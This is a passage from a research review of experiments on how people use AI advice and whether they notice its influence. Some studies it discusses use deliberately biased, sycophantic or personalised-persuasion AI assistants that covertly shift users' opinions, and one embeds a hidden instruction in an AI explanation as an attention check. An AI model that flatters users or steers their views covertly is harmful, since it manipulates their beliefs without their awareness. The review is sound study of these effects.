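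People turned down good advice when they expected someone to look at how much they had used it. It is less certain that they did so because they were worried about their image. They may also have taken the announcement of a review to mean that the researcher disapproved of using AI, or it may have made them think more about each switch. Before the call, 42 people in the review group said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 in the other group. This supports Almog's interpretation, though discomfort about the call may not be why they switched less.

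### Asking for advice and merely seeing it

A person who has consulted an AI may explain that she did not know the answer and wanted help. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report five experiments with 3,132 people in total. These allow a partial test of whether the advice has its effect only when people want help. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and were free to decline. The researchers chose questions that the AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be sensible delegation.

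In one of the experiments (843 people), a random half could request the AI's answer to each question. In another (853 people), a random half saw the AI's answer automatically. Both experiments also randomly varied whether people gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

| Share of questions people declined to answer | Without AI | With AI | Drop (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
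| On request, no payment | 32% | 2% | 30 points (2.7) |
| On request, payment | 41% | 8% | 33 points (3.2) |
| Displayed, no payment | 35% | 1% | 33 points (2.9) |
| Displayed, payment | 39% | 7% | 32 points (3.2) |

The effect of AI is very large relative to its standard error in every row. AI also made people less accurate. Without payment, those who could request advice answered 11% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for those who could not.

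A decision to seek help cannot be necessary for the drop, since the drop was just as large when advice was displayed without a request. It is harder to say whether asking makes any difference. Without payment, the drop was about 3 points larger for displayed advice, with an interval, based on the two standard errors, from 4 points smaller to 11 points larger. Marcoccia and colleagues also recruited separate samples for the two experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to request advice or have it displayed. A proper test would randomly assign people to the two formats within one experiment.

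In the experiment with advice on request, the researchers randomised access to the AI, and participants decided whether to use it. The 30-point drop is therefore the effect of having the option to request advice. Participants requested the AI's answer for about five of the six questions on average. Comparing people who requested advice with people who didn't would lose the benefit of random assignment, because the two groups probably differed in how much they knew about the films.

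### What a label changes

An experimenter knows exactly what she changed on the screen but doesn't always know how that affected people's thinking. Hainmueller and colleagues discuss an immigration experiment in which a news story featured either a Mexican or a Russian immigrant. Readers may also have drawn conclusions about the immigrant's education, language or religion, and the design can't separate the effects of these attributes from the effect of his ethnicity. The researchers call such attributes "aliased".

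"AI" is a label of the same kind. It may lead people to think that the adviser is accurate, impartial, ignorant of the particular case, or unable to take the blame. Participants in Krügel and colleagues' study rated ChatGPT lower in moral authority than the moral advisor (2.28 against 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 6). Yet among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT found the same advice more plausible. If both beliefs affected decisions, they did so in opposite directions, and the label's small overall effect could be the result of two larger effects partly cancelling out.

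The difficulty is greater when the advisers are real. Maier and colleagues' AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and it affirmed what the participant was planning far more often. Any of these differences could have affected donations. Labels can also fail. Although the researchers promised no deception, only 64% of the people advised by a human believed it.

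Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by stating the attributes that a label might imply and varying them separately. If every recommendation comes with the adviser's accuracy, the word "AI" is less likely to change what people assume about accuracy. This works only for assumptions that the researcher has thought of. For example, most experiments on AI advice would not reveal an effect of position because they show everyone the same layout.

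### Whether people would do the same outside the experiment

Many manipulated-feature experiments ask people what they would do in imaginary situations. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared such answers with real votes in Switzerland, where citizens of some towns had decided by referendum which immigrants to naturalise. The most accurate design showed survey participants profiles of two immigrants side by side. Its estimates of each attribute's effect were, on average, within 2 percentage points of the real effects.

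Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, had much less success with employers. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications for apprenticeships in Germany. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to take part in a survey, and 480 decided which of eight very similar fictional applicants they would invite.

| Effect on the chance of an invitation | Real applications | Survey |
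|---|---|---|
| Turkish rather than German name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Some college rather than none | +2.8 points (not significant) | −5.0 points |

Employers might hide discrimination in a survey, but they have little reason to hide their views of college dropouts, and the survey was wrong about those too. It was also no more accurate among employers who took more time or were less inclined to give socially desirable answers.

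The mismatch could arise even if the employers accurately reported what they would do, because an average marginal effect depends on the mix of options, and a real applicant competes with whoever else has applied. Forster and Neugebauer acknowledge in a later reply, *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* (2025), that the applicant pools differed and that a survey can hardly reproduce the real one exactly. They regard this as a further reason not to use such surveys to predict behaviour. They are right when prediction is the goal, since a researcher can't correct for a pool she hasn't observed.

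Neither comparison involved AI advice. Almog's participants made real decisions for money, so his results don't depend on people predicting their own behaviour. But a gig worker labelling blurred photographs for a stranger has less to lose than a doctor whose colleagues can see how often she defers to the AI. Almog expects image concerns to be stronger at work, which is plausible, but his experiment didn't test it.

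### Effects without the thinking behind them

Even a precise and realistic estimate of a feature's effect doesn't show how the feature had that effect. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people follow moral advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma, and then find it plausible because they have followed it. They infer this mostly by elimination, as neither the argument nor the adviser seemed to matter much. Varying the dilemma would test whether advice has more influence when a decision is more distressing, but all of their participants faced the same one.

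They also dismiss the possibility that ChatGPT's name made the advice seem more plausible before people decided, arguing that this would require randomisation to have failed. But a label can change how people read a text even when the groups are perfectly balanced, for instance because they expect little of a chatbot and are pleasantly surprised. Participants rated plausibility only after giving their judgment, so the ratings are consistent with the advice coming to seem more plausible either before or after they decided.

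Marcoccia and colleagues are more cautious about their own, much larger effect. They suggest that people may stop saying "I don't know" because they trust the AI, because having an answer available makes it seem easier to commit to one, or because fluent text cuts short the doubt that would otherwise make them pause. Only one of their experiments measured confidence. When no money was at stake, it averaged 76 out of 100 with access to the AI and 30 without it. People evidently weren't just copying answers they didn't believe, but all three explanations can account for higher confidence. Further experiments that vary the advice could help to separate them. For example, if a hesitant, badly written answer suppressed "I don't know" just as much as a polished one, fluency would be an unlikely explanation.

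## The view that the decision should be traced as it happens

Experiments that vary the advice show the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but not the steps in between, which participants may have forgotten by the time they explain themselves. Process tracing records what people look at, open, say or do while they are still deciding. Researchers need a further assumption to infer from this behaviour what the person was thinking.

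| Method | What the researcher records | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | What people say while they decide | Speaking doesn't change the decision, and people say what they are attending to |
| Eye tracking | Where the eyes rest, and for how long | People are thinking about what they look at |
| Information board | Which items people open, and in what order | People open what they need, and would need the same items if nothing were hidden |
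| Timing and revision logs | How long each step takes and which answers change | Time on a page is time spent considering it |

An information board hides each item behind a labelled box. In a study of AI advice, a doctor might have to click once to see the AI's stated confidence and again to see its explanation. If she never opens the explanation, its content can't have influenced her, a firmer conclusion than most methods in this field allow. But she may open it and still ignore it. Clicking also takes more effort than reading an ordinary screen, so she may see less information than she otherwise would.

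### Speaking a thought and explaining it

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) gives the standard account of why thinking aloud might work where later questions fail. Ericsson and Simon assumed that people can directly report only what is in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at a time. Someone asked later has to retrieve the thought from long-term memory, if it was stored there at all, or infer what she was thinking.

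Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can say "315" when she reaches that intermediate product, because the number is already in her mind as a word. On this account, saying it should not affect the calculation. If she is picturing something, she has to find words for it, which takes time but should not change the course of her thinking. But if a researcher asks for her reasons, she may not have been thinking of any. She then has to come up with them, and these new thoughts can change what she does next.

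Ericsson and Simon found support for this in earlier experiments. In one by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart and 20 worked silently. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but thinking aloud took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith had people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs. Those who had to state a reason for every move needed fewer moves and later did better on a harder version. Wilder and Harvey found a similar improvement when people gave their reasons silently, so the benefit seems to come from finding reasons rather than speaking. That would also explain why Tao and colleagues' students accepted fewer flawed suggestions when they had to justify each decision.

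Ericsson and Simon used the same model to answer Nisbett and Wilson. They argued that many of the sceptical experiments questioned people too late, or asked for something that had never been in their memory, such as how they would have reacted to a different version of what they read. This convincingly defends people's memory, but it also means that they have to guess when a researcher asks which feature changed their decision. The same problem weakens counterfactual reports, unless the participant answered before seeing the advice and still remembers her answer.

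Thinking aloud leaves gaps too. As people practise a task, the intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, so they can't report them. A radiologist who has accepted hundreds of an AI's readings may say nothing as she accepts the next one, but her silence wouldn't show that the AI had no influence. People who think aloud also generally don't give reasons unless someone asks. A researcher might hear "it says forty, that's high, pressure's stable" and have to infer the reason.

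### Whether thinking aloud changes the decision

*Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reviews the evidence on whether such methods alter performance. It cites Fox and colleagues' 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found that, on average, people performed no differently when they only voiced their thoughts, but better when they had to add something, such as an explanation. This is close to what Ericsson and Simon predicted, but there are exceptions. In one experiment, thinking aloud without explaining raised older adults' scores on a reasoning test by the equivalent of 11 IQ points, and the researchers could not establish why.

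An average near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose the better of two gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. Averaged over all four tasks, the difference was not significant. The drop in addition was unsurprising because adding numbers mentally puts a heavy load on short-term memory, but the gambles met Ericsson and Simon's conditions, under which thinking aloud should not change accuracy. Each figure compares six students with six others, so the true effects could be much smaller.

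Russo and colleagues found substantial forgetting or invention in people's reports in all four tasks, even though they questioned people immediately after each problem. They judged these reports against what other students had said while working. They concluded that researchers should test the method on each task instead of relying on theory. For AI advice, this means including a group that decides in silence and checking whether it follows the advice as often as the group that speaks while deciding.

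Choi and Arguello (2026), in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, asked 44 people how thinking aloud had affected them while they searched the web and took notes on gut health. Five said it helped them focus, while three said it broke their concentration. One wrote that it "made me second guess why I was doing it that way". Researchers studying AI advice often want to measure this kind of second-guessing. But the study had no silent group for comparison, and the answers are people's own accounts of what influenced them, so they can suggest side effects but not establish them.

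In the standard study, researchers collect a confidence rating before they show the advice, and even this rating can have side effects. Double and Birney found in an experiment that giving such ratings during a reasoning test helped people who had been confident in their reasoning beforehand and hurt those who had not. In later work, the effect was weaker when the question used the word "likely" instead of "confident". Studies with general knowledge questions and word puzzles have found little or no effect.

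### Physicians with safe and unsafe advice

Participants can wear eye-tracking glasses and work in silence. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, recorded where intensive-care physicians looked as they treated simulated patients with sepsis. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, report the decisions from the same experiment. The experiment had 38 physicians, and the gaze results in both papers come from the 19 with usable recordings, so the second paper doesn't independently confirm the first.

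Each physician saw six patients in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. The physician examined the patient and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses and four AI explanations: how much better the recommendation scored than the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training examples. The physician could then revise her doses, and afterwards said whether she would stop the recommendation if it were about to take effect automatically. The researchers had made up the recommendations, which were safe for four patients and unsafe for two, with doses far too high or too low.

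| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Fixations on the whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Fixations on an explanation | 75 | 94 |

Festor and colleagues report in their abstract that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this figure includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. The 29% rejection figure for safe advice excludes them, even though physicians asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so the two figures are not comparable.

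Nagendran and colleagues found that physicians paid more attention to the recommendation when it was unsafe, but not clearly more to the explanations. They conclude that explanations did not appear to protect physicians from bad advice. But the data can't rule out a sizeable increase in attention to the explanations. If the two averages are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 fewer fixations to 42 more, and 42 more would be a rise of over half. Each patient's explanations were also identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so the experiment doesn't show whether physicians would study an explanation that exposed a flaw in the advice.

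Another concern is that, because of the lost recordings, the gaze results mostly describe junior physicians. Senior physicians made up 55% of all participants but only 32% of those with usable gaze data, which implies that they were nearly 80% of those without. Festor and colleagues saw no evidence that the loss introduced bias, but a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

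After the last patient, the physicians rated how useful the explanations had been. These ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations for any of the four explanation types. Nagendran and colleagues also found no clear relation between fixations and the weight of advice. They take the first result as a sign that self-reports miss important parts of how people interact with AI. That may be true, but the lack of correlation doesn't show whether the ratings or the gaze data were the worse guide to what the physicians used.

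### When people attend to explanations

The physicians saw advice on only six patients each. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) logged many more decisions and recorded time instead of gaze. Their analysis covers 283 people who each predicted whether 15 university students would drop out. For each student, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's prediction, and chose again. In most groups, the AI's prediction came with an explanation.

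People spent about half as long on the second choice when the AI agreed with their first. This is consistent with people consulting explanations mainly to settle a disagreement. In 45% of cases they took less than five seconds.

The researchers also tested whether participants read the explanations by hiding an instruction in one of them to choose the incorrect answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this test. Most probably hadn't read the explanation closely, but some may have read the instruction and refused to give an answer that they and the AI both thought was wrong. The AI agreed with every participant's first choice on this task, so the result is also weak evidence of how people read explanations when the AI contradicts them.

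A quick look isn't necessarily careless. People who made the second choice in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than twenty. The quicker cases were probably easier, so this doesn't show that speed is harmless, but it does suggest that some people got all they needed from a glance. The physicians may have too. They didn't look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice, which Festor and colleagues interpret as no outward sign of wanting to find out what was wrong. But the physicians had just examined the patient and could compare an extreme dose with what they remembered.

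### What a long look means

People also look at advice in order to reject it. The physicians looked more at unsafe advice than at safe advice, and stopped it far more often. Nagendran and colleagues mention a study by Cao and Huang that found the opposite pattern in a spatial reasoning task, where people who looked more at the AI's recommendation agreed with it more. So a researcher can't tell whether advice persuaded someone just from how long she looked at it.

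She may also have looked for a long time because the display was hard to read. Relative to the space it occupied, the explanation based on training examples received the most gaze of the four, about 6 times what chance would predict, and the ranking of inputs received the least, about 3 times. Yet physicians rated the usefulness of the training examples at 1.4 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.2 for explanations in general. The training examples were mostly text and the ranking was mostly graphical, so the difference in gaze may reflect reading time.

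Timing logs have the same problem. Spillner and colleagues found that people spent about four times as long on the second choice with a written explanation as with no explanation. The written explanation also seemed more persuasive, at least to people with no experience of AI. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if it was right and 73% if it was wrong. They evidently spent the extra time without getting much better at telling good advice from bad. The researchers added the written explanation in a second round of the study, with a different AI model, so the differences from no explanation may not be due to the explanation alone.

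People tend to blink less when they concentrate, so blink rate is another measure of attention. The physicians blinked about 6 times a minute while looking at the patient's chart and 20 times while looking at the AI screen. By this measure they concentrated much harder on the chart, even though they looked at the AI screen far more relative to its size.

Someone can also look in the right place and misunderstand what she sees, and a recording of her looking would not reveal the mistake. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers, forecasts with shading that was wider on days when the AI was less certain. When asked to identify the most and least certain days, the staff had average F1 scores of only 0.38 and 0.31 respectively.

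### Varying the display while recording gaze

In the second part of the study, Rollwagen and colleagues ran an experiment with eye tracking. Each participant accepted or declined each of six suggested changes to a shift plan, once with brief explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without, in random order.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
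| Share of gaze on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Average time on the advice | 28 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Average time on the shift plan | 124 seconds | 104 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |

The changes in gaze share were statistically significant, and Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the advice against the plan. But part of the shift is arithmetic, because the explanations added text to the advice area and shares must add up to 100%. If people had spent the full 124 seconds on the plan in both versions, its share would still have fallen by about 8 points, two thirds of the fall implied by the average times. The 20-second drop in time on the plan would be better evidence of less checking, but the researchers found no reliable change in absolute times.

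Drawing people's eyes to the advice hardly changed how often they followed it, on average. With only 16 people, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. The explanations could also have led people to accept some suggestions and decline others, leaving the average about the same. Participants were thinking aloud as well, which may have affected where they looked.

A researcher can learn more by varying the content of an explanation while keeping its length and layout the same. Suppose a random half of participants see a sound explanation and the rest see a flawed one. If the two groups follow the advice at different rates, the content made a difference, even if people only glanced at it. If they follow it equally often, there is no sign that the content affected the group as a whole, however long people looked. The researcher can also test for confusion by keeping the content and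 making the wording clumsier. If people then look for longer but decide the same way, they probably spent the extra time deciphering the text.

Nagendran and colleagues propose a similar design, in which people receive safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. This would test whether good explanations help people reject unsafe advice in particular, and the gaze data would show whether they had looked at the explanation.

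People choose where to look, so comparing those who looked with those who didn't would not reveal the effect of looking itself. But the researcher can randomly place the explanation in the centre or the corner of the screen, and then calculate:

effect of looking = change in follow rate / change in share of people who look

Suppose 40% of people look at the explanation when it is in the corner and 80% look when it is in the centre, and that moving it to the centre raises the follow rate from 50% to 58%. The estimated effect of looking is then 8/40, or 20 percentage points. This estimate applies only to people who look when the explanation is in the centre but not when it is in the corner, and it is valid only if nobody does the reverse.

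The calculation also assumes that position affects decisions only by getting people to look at the explanation, which could easily be false. A central position may suggest that the explanation is important, or draw people's eyes away from the case, as may have happened with the shift plan. Nagendran and colleagues rotated their four explanations around the corners of the screen to keep position from distorting the comparison, but 19 physicians are far too few for this kind of estimate.

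## Do people notice that AI advice changed their answer?

People may know that AI advice changed their answer even if they don't know why they followed it. The change is easy to notice in a study where they answer once before seeing the advice and again afterward. But people often see an AI's answer before forming their own, so to say whether it influenced them, they have to imagine what they would have thought without it.

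### Moral advice from the first ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether people notice that AI advice changed their answer. They ran the experiment in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, so the evidence is early. They had asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. Participants read one of these answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. They then judged either the case of the stranger on the bridge, which the researchers used again in their 2025 experiment, or a case in which switching the trolley to another track kills one person instead of five.

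The advice influenced judgments in both dilemmas, and in the bridge dilemma it reversed the majority view. The researchers then asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would.

That figure alone doesn't show that anyone was mistaken. Suppose 70% of people approve of the sacrifice after reading advice for it, 30% approve after reading advice against it, and 50% would approve with no advice. If the advice pushed nobody toward the opposite answer, it changed the answers of 20% of each group. The other 80% would be right to say that it didn't change theirs.

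Stronger evidence comes from reconstructing the judgments that participants believed they would have made without the advice. Krügel and colleagues did this by reversing the judgment of everyone who said they would have judged differently. Participants were randomly assigned to the advice they read, so if their beliefs were accurate, the reconstructed judgments should not depend on that advice. In the invented example, both groups would return to 50%. In the experiment, the reconstructed judgments still followed the advice in both dilemmas, regardless of who had supposedly given it. Participants as a group were therefore wrong about what they would have thought, although we can't tell what any individual would have thought.

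Only one of the four comparisons, the bridge dilemma with the moral advisor, showed a clearly smaller effect of the advice in the reconstructed judgments. This is odd, because if a random 20% of people had said they would have judged differently, reversing their judgments would have shrunk the gap in the example from 40 points to 24. So the people who admitted an influence may not have been mainly those who had followed the advice. Some may have rejected it and felt provoked by it, and others may have misread the question. Each group also had only about 100 people, so a moderate reduction could have gone undetected.

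Participants were more likely to think that advice had influenced other people than themselves. Only 67% thought the others would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. Pronin's introspection illusion would predict this pattern.

As in the 2025 experiment, the analysis includes only people who could identify the adviser and the advice, here 767 of 1,851. The researchers planned this exclusion, so the 80% comes from people who had taken in the advice and should have had the best chance of noticing its effect.

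AI advice also varies in how much it changes people's answers. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, tested both dilemmas in Japan with advice written by GPT-4. Among 111 people who received no advice, 50.5% approved of using the switch and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Advice shifted judgments about the switch but had no significant effect on judgments about the bridge. In the United States, advice had reversed the majority view on the bridge. A participant in Japan who denied that the advice had changed her judgment about the bridge would therefore probably have been right.

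### Writing with a biased assistant

People can also get AI advice while they are still forming an opinion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. For half of those with the assistant, the suggestions supported the view that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

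People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue for its side in their posts. Many also expressed different opinions afterwards. In a survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument." Of those whose own view matched the assistant's, 34% agreed, compared with about 20% of those who held the opposite view. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the assistant's influence.

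These percentages only weakly support that conclusion. The survey's 10-point rise could have happened with as few as one person in ten changing their answer, and more people than that said they were influenced. The posts changed more than the survey answers did, but the statement is too vague to compare with the change in the posts. It combines "inspired" with "changed" and "thinking" with "argument", so a participant who accepted a sentence she might have written anyway could reasonably agree or disagree.

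The evidence that people missed the assistant's bias is stronger. The assistant was meant to favor one side, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported that side. Yet only 30% of participants who held the opposite view and 10% of those who agreed with that side said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

The most direct sign that people lost track of their own opinions is that the assistant shifted what they recalled believing before the writing task by 14% of a standard deviation. Random assignment should have made these earlier beliefs about the same in every group. The researchers asked about them only at the end, because people asked beforehand might have felt committed to their answers. The effect is small, but it resembles the one in Goethals and Reckman's students, who remembered having always held the opinion that a discussion had just given them. It also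 complicates the comparison between 34% and 20%, because someone the assistant had persuaded might remember agreeing with it all along, and the researchers would then have counted her among the people who shared its view.

A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026), avoided this problem by recording opinions in advance. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

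In the first, people wrote about standardised testing, and a biased assistant shifted their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with people who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. These people might think they had resisted the assistant, because their essays contain nothing it wrote. The assistant also shifted opinions more than reading a list of the same arguments before writing did.

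In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions on topics such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before the writing task. People with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while those without one did not. Most people exposed to the suggestions denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. The advance measurements make this result more convincing than the 2023 one, because the shift no longer depends on what people remember. Some of the people who denied an influence may still have been right, since the average shift could have come from a minority. It would be useful to check whether people who reported an influence had moved further from their earlier opinions than those who denied one.

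### Which source moved them more

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying four products from Amazon for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants first read the description. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four of the reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. After each step, participants rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it on five-point scales, so their ratings can be compared before and after each new piece of information.

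The summaries and the reviews could each be positive or negative. To make a pair of opposite summaries, the researchers rewrote Amazon's real one so that, for instance, a fast autofocus became a slow one. Every participant saw all four combinations, one for each product. The influence of a source is the change in the rating immediately after it appeared, counted as positive if the rating moved in the source's direction:

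influence = (rating after − rating before) × direction of the source

The direction is 1 for a positive source and −1 for a negative one. If someone's rating falls from 4 to 2 after a negative summary, the summary's influence is (2 − 4) × (−1) = 2.

On average, the AI summary moved both ratings about 0.6 points in its direction. Its effect on feelings about the product was about half a point larger when it came before the reviews than after. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the reviews and the summary conflicted, the reviews moved people more.

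After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been for the decision. The reviews were ranked most helpful, with an average rank of 1.33, compared with 2.31 for the description and 2.36 for the summary. Wang and colleagues then compared these rankings with the measured influence, in what they describe as an exploratory analysis that they had not planned in advance.

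People who ranked a source higher also tended to change their answers more after seeing it, but the correlations were only 0.22 to 0.25. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that participants could tell which source had changed their answers. But these correlations, like Cash and Oppenheimer's, compare different people, so they don't show whether a person knows which of two sources changed her answer more.

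Wang and colleagues also compared the reviews and the AI summary for the same person and product. For purchase ratings, the source that participants ranked higher was also the more influential one in 67.4% of cases. Most errors understated the AI summary's influence. In 27.8% of cases, participants ranked the reviews higher although the summary had moved them more, and in 4.8% they made the opposite mistake. The figures for feelings about the product were nearly the same.

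A match rate of 67.4% sounds respectable, but someone who named the reviews every time, without thinking about her own decision at all, would also have been right quite often. The published figures allow an estimate of how often. Participants ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases. If they were wrong in 4.8%, they were right in the other 10.8%, and the rest of the table follows:

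| Purchase ratings | AI summary moved them more | Reviews moved them more |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the AI summary higher | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Ranked the reviews higher | 27.8% | 56.6% |

Always naming the reviews as the bigger influence would have been right in 61.4% of cases, the total of the last column. Participants were right only 6 points more often, or about 5 points more often for feelings about the product. Their rankings were still informative. The AI summary had moved them more in 69% of the cases where they ranked it higher, compared with 33% of the cases where they ranked the reviews higher.

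However, the table shows the AI summary as the more influential source in 38.6% of cases, whereas Wang and colleagues put this at about 27 to 28%. If their figure applied to the same cases, always naming the reviews would be right 72 to 73% of the time, and participants would have done worse than that.

The discrepancy may come from ties, in which both sources moved a rating equally or not at all. Purchase ratings stayed the same after the AI summary in 60% of cases when the two sources agreed and in 48% when they conflicted. After the reviews, the figures were 45% and 24%, respectively. If these outcomes were independent, neither source would have moved the rating in about 27% of the cases where they agreed. But the three published shares of matches and errors add up to 100%, leaving no separate category for ties, and the paper does not explain how ties were counted.

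The figures would be consistent if the researchers left ties out of the match rate but included them when calculating the 27 to 28%. About three cases in ten would have to be ties, which is plausible given how many ratings did not change. The 27 to 28% may also just repeat the share of cases in which people understated the AI's role. Under either explanation, 61% is roughly the right benchmark. If the researchers counted ties as matches, the benchmark could be as high as 72%.

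A larger problem is that participants can find information helpful even when it doesn't change their rating. Suppose a participant reads a glowing AI summary and her rating rises from 3 to 5. She then reads four glowing reviews, which cannot raise it any further. By the researchers' measure, only the summary influenced her. But the reviews may have reassured her that the summary was right, and without them she might not have been willing to buy the product. If she ranks the reviews as more helpful, her answer is correct, but the analysis counts her as understating the AI's influence. Such cases could be common, because the summary had its largest effect when it came first.

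Wang and colleagues conclude that AI influenced people without their recognising it. Their data show only that people's opinions of a source are a poor guide to how far it moved them. To test whether people recognised the influence, researchers would have to ask participants how much each source had changed their rating. They could then compare the answers with the recorded changes, separately for those who saw the summary first and those who saw it second.

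### When people do report an influence

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, did ask about influence. Their 240 participants, all with some investing experience, ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed the ranking with an AI model, and then ranked the companies again. The researchers chose companies for which any order was defensible and assigned the AI a ranking to argue for, whatever the participant thought. For a random half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their circumstances, such as job, age, income and values.

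| | Generic arguments | Personalised arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Movement towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influence (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant. Personalised arguments influenced people more, and people reported feeling more influenced. But they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent, so a researcher who had asked only for opinions of the AI would have missed the effect. The experiment also tested matching the AI's conversational style to the participant's personality, but this had no reliable effect on rankings or felt influence.

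These participants could notice the AI's influence more easily than those who read moral advice or wrote with an assistant. They had ranked the companies beforehand, and the screen showed their ranking beside the AI's during the conversation. Someone who had swapped two companies could infer from the swap that the AI had influenced her. This is a sound way to reach a correct answer, but it requires a first answer to compare with.

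Even here, people's reports did not reflect every difference in how much the AI influenced them. People who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it (a correlation of 0.40), but they did not report significantly more influence (a correlation of 0.12). The first correlation is partly arithmetic, because someone who starts with the AI's ranking can't move any closer to it.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that recognising the AI's influence did not help people resist it. Their experiment can't really show this, because participants rated the influence only after giving their final ranking. Anyone who had noticed it earlier and resisted would have had little influence to report. Participants also had little reason to resist, since no ranking was wrong and most of them thought the AI's ranking was good.

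### Whether a warning helps

A better test is to warn people before the AI can influence them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI model instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw no warning. A banner above the chat told a second group only that the chatbot was an AI, and told a third that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth group's banner added to the third group's warning that this can harm relationships and well-being.

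The label that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. The table shows the effects of the other two labels, in standard deviations, compared with no label.

| | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the AI | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity of the AI | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
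| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The effects in the first two rows were statistically significant, and those in the last two were not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI without making them less susceptible to it. But perceived objectivity fell hardly more than people's belief that they were in the right. The 95% intervals for that belief include reductions of up to about 0.2, and the researchers had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, so the warnings may have helped a little. It is also hard to judge how much they would have needed to help, because the experiment had no ordinary AI to compare with the flattering one.

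Warnings did not help in the second autocomplete experiment either. According to Dolan, the researchers told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Opinions shifted as much as they did without a warning.

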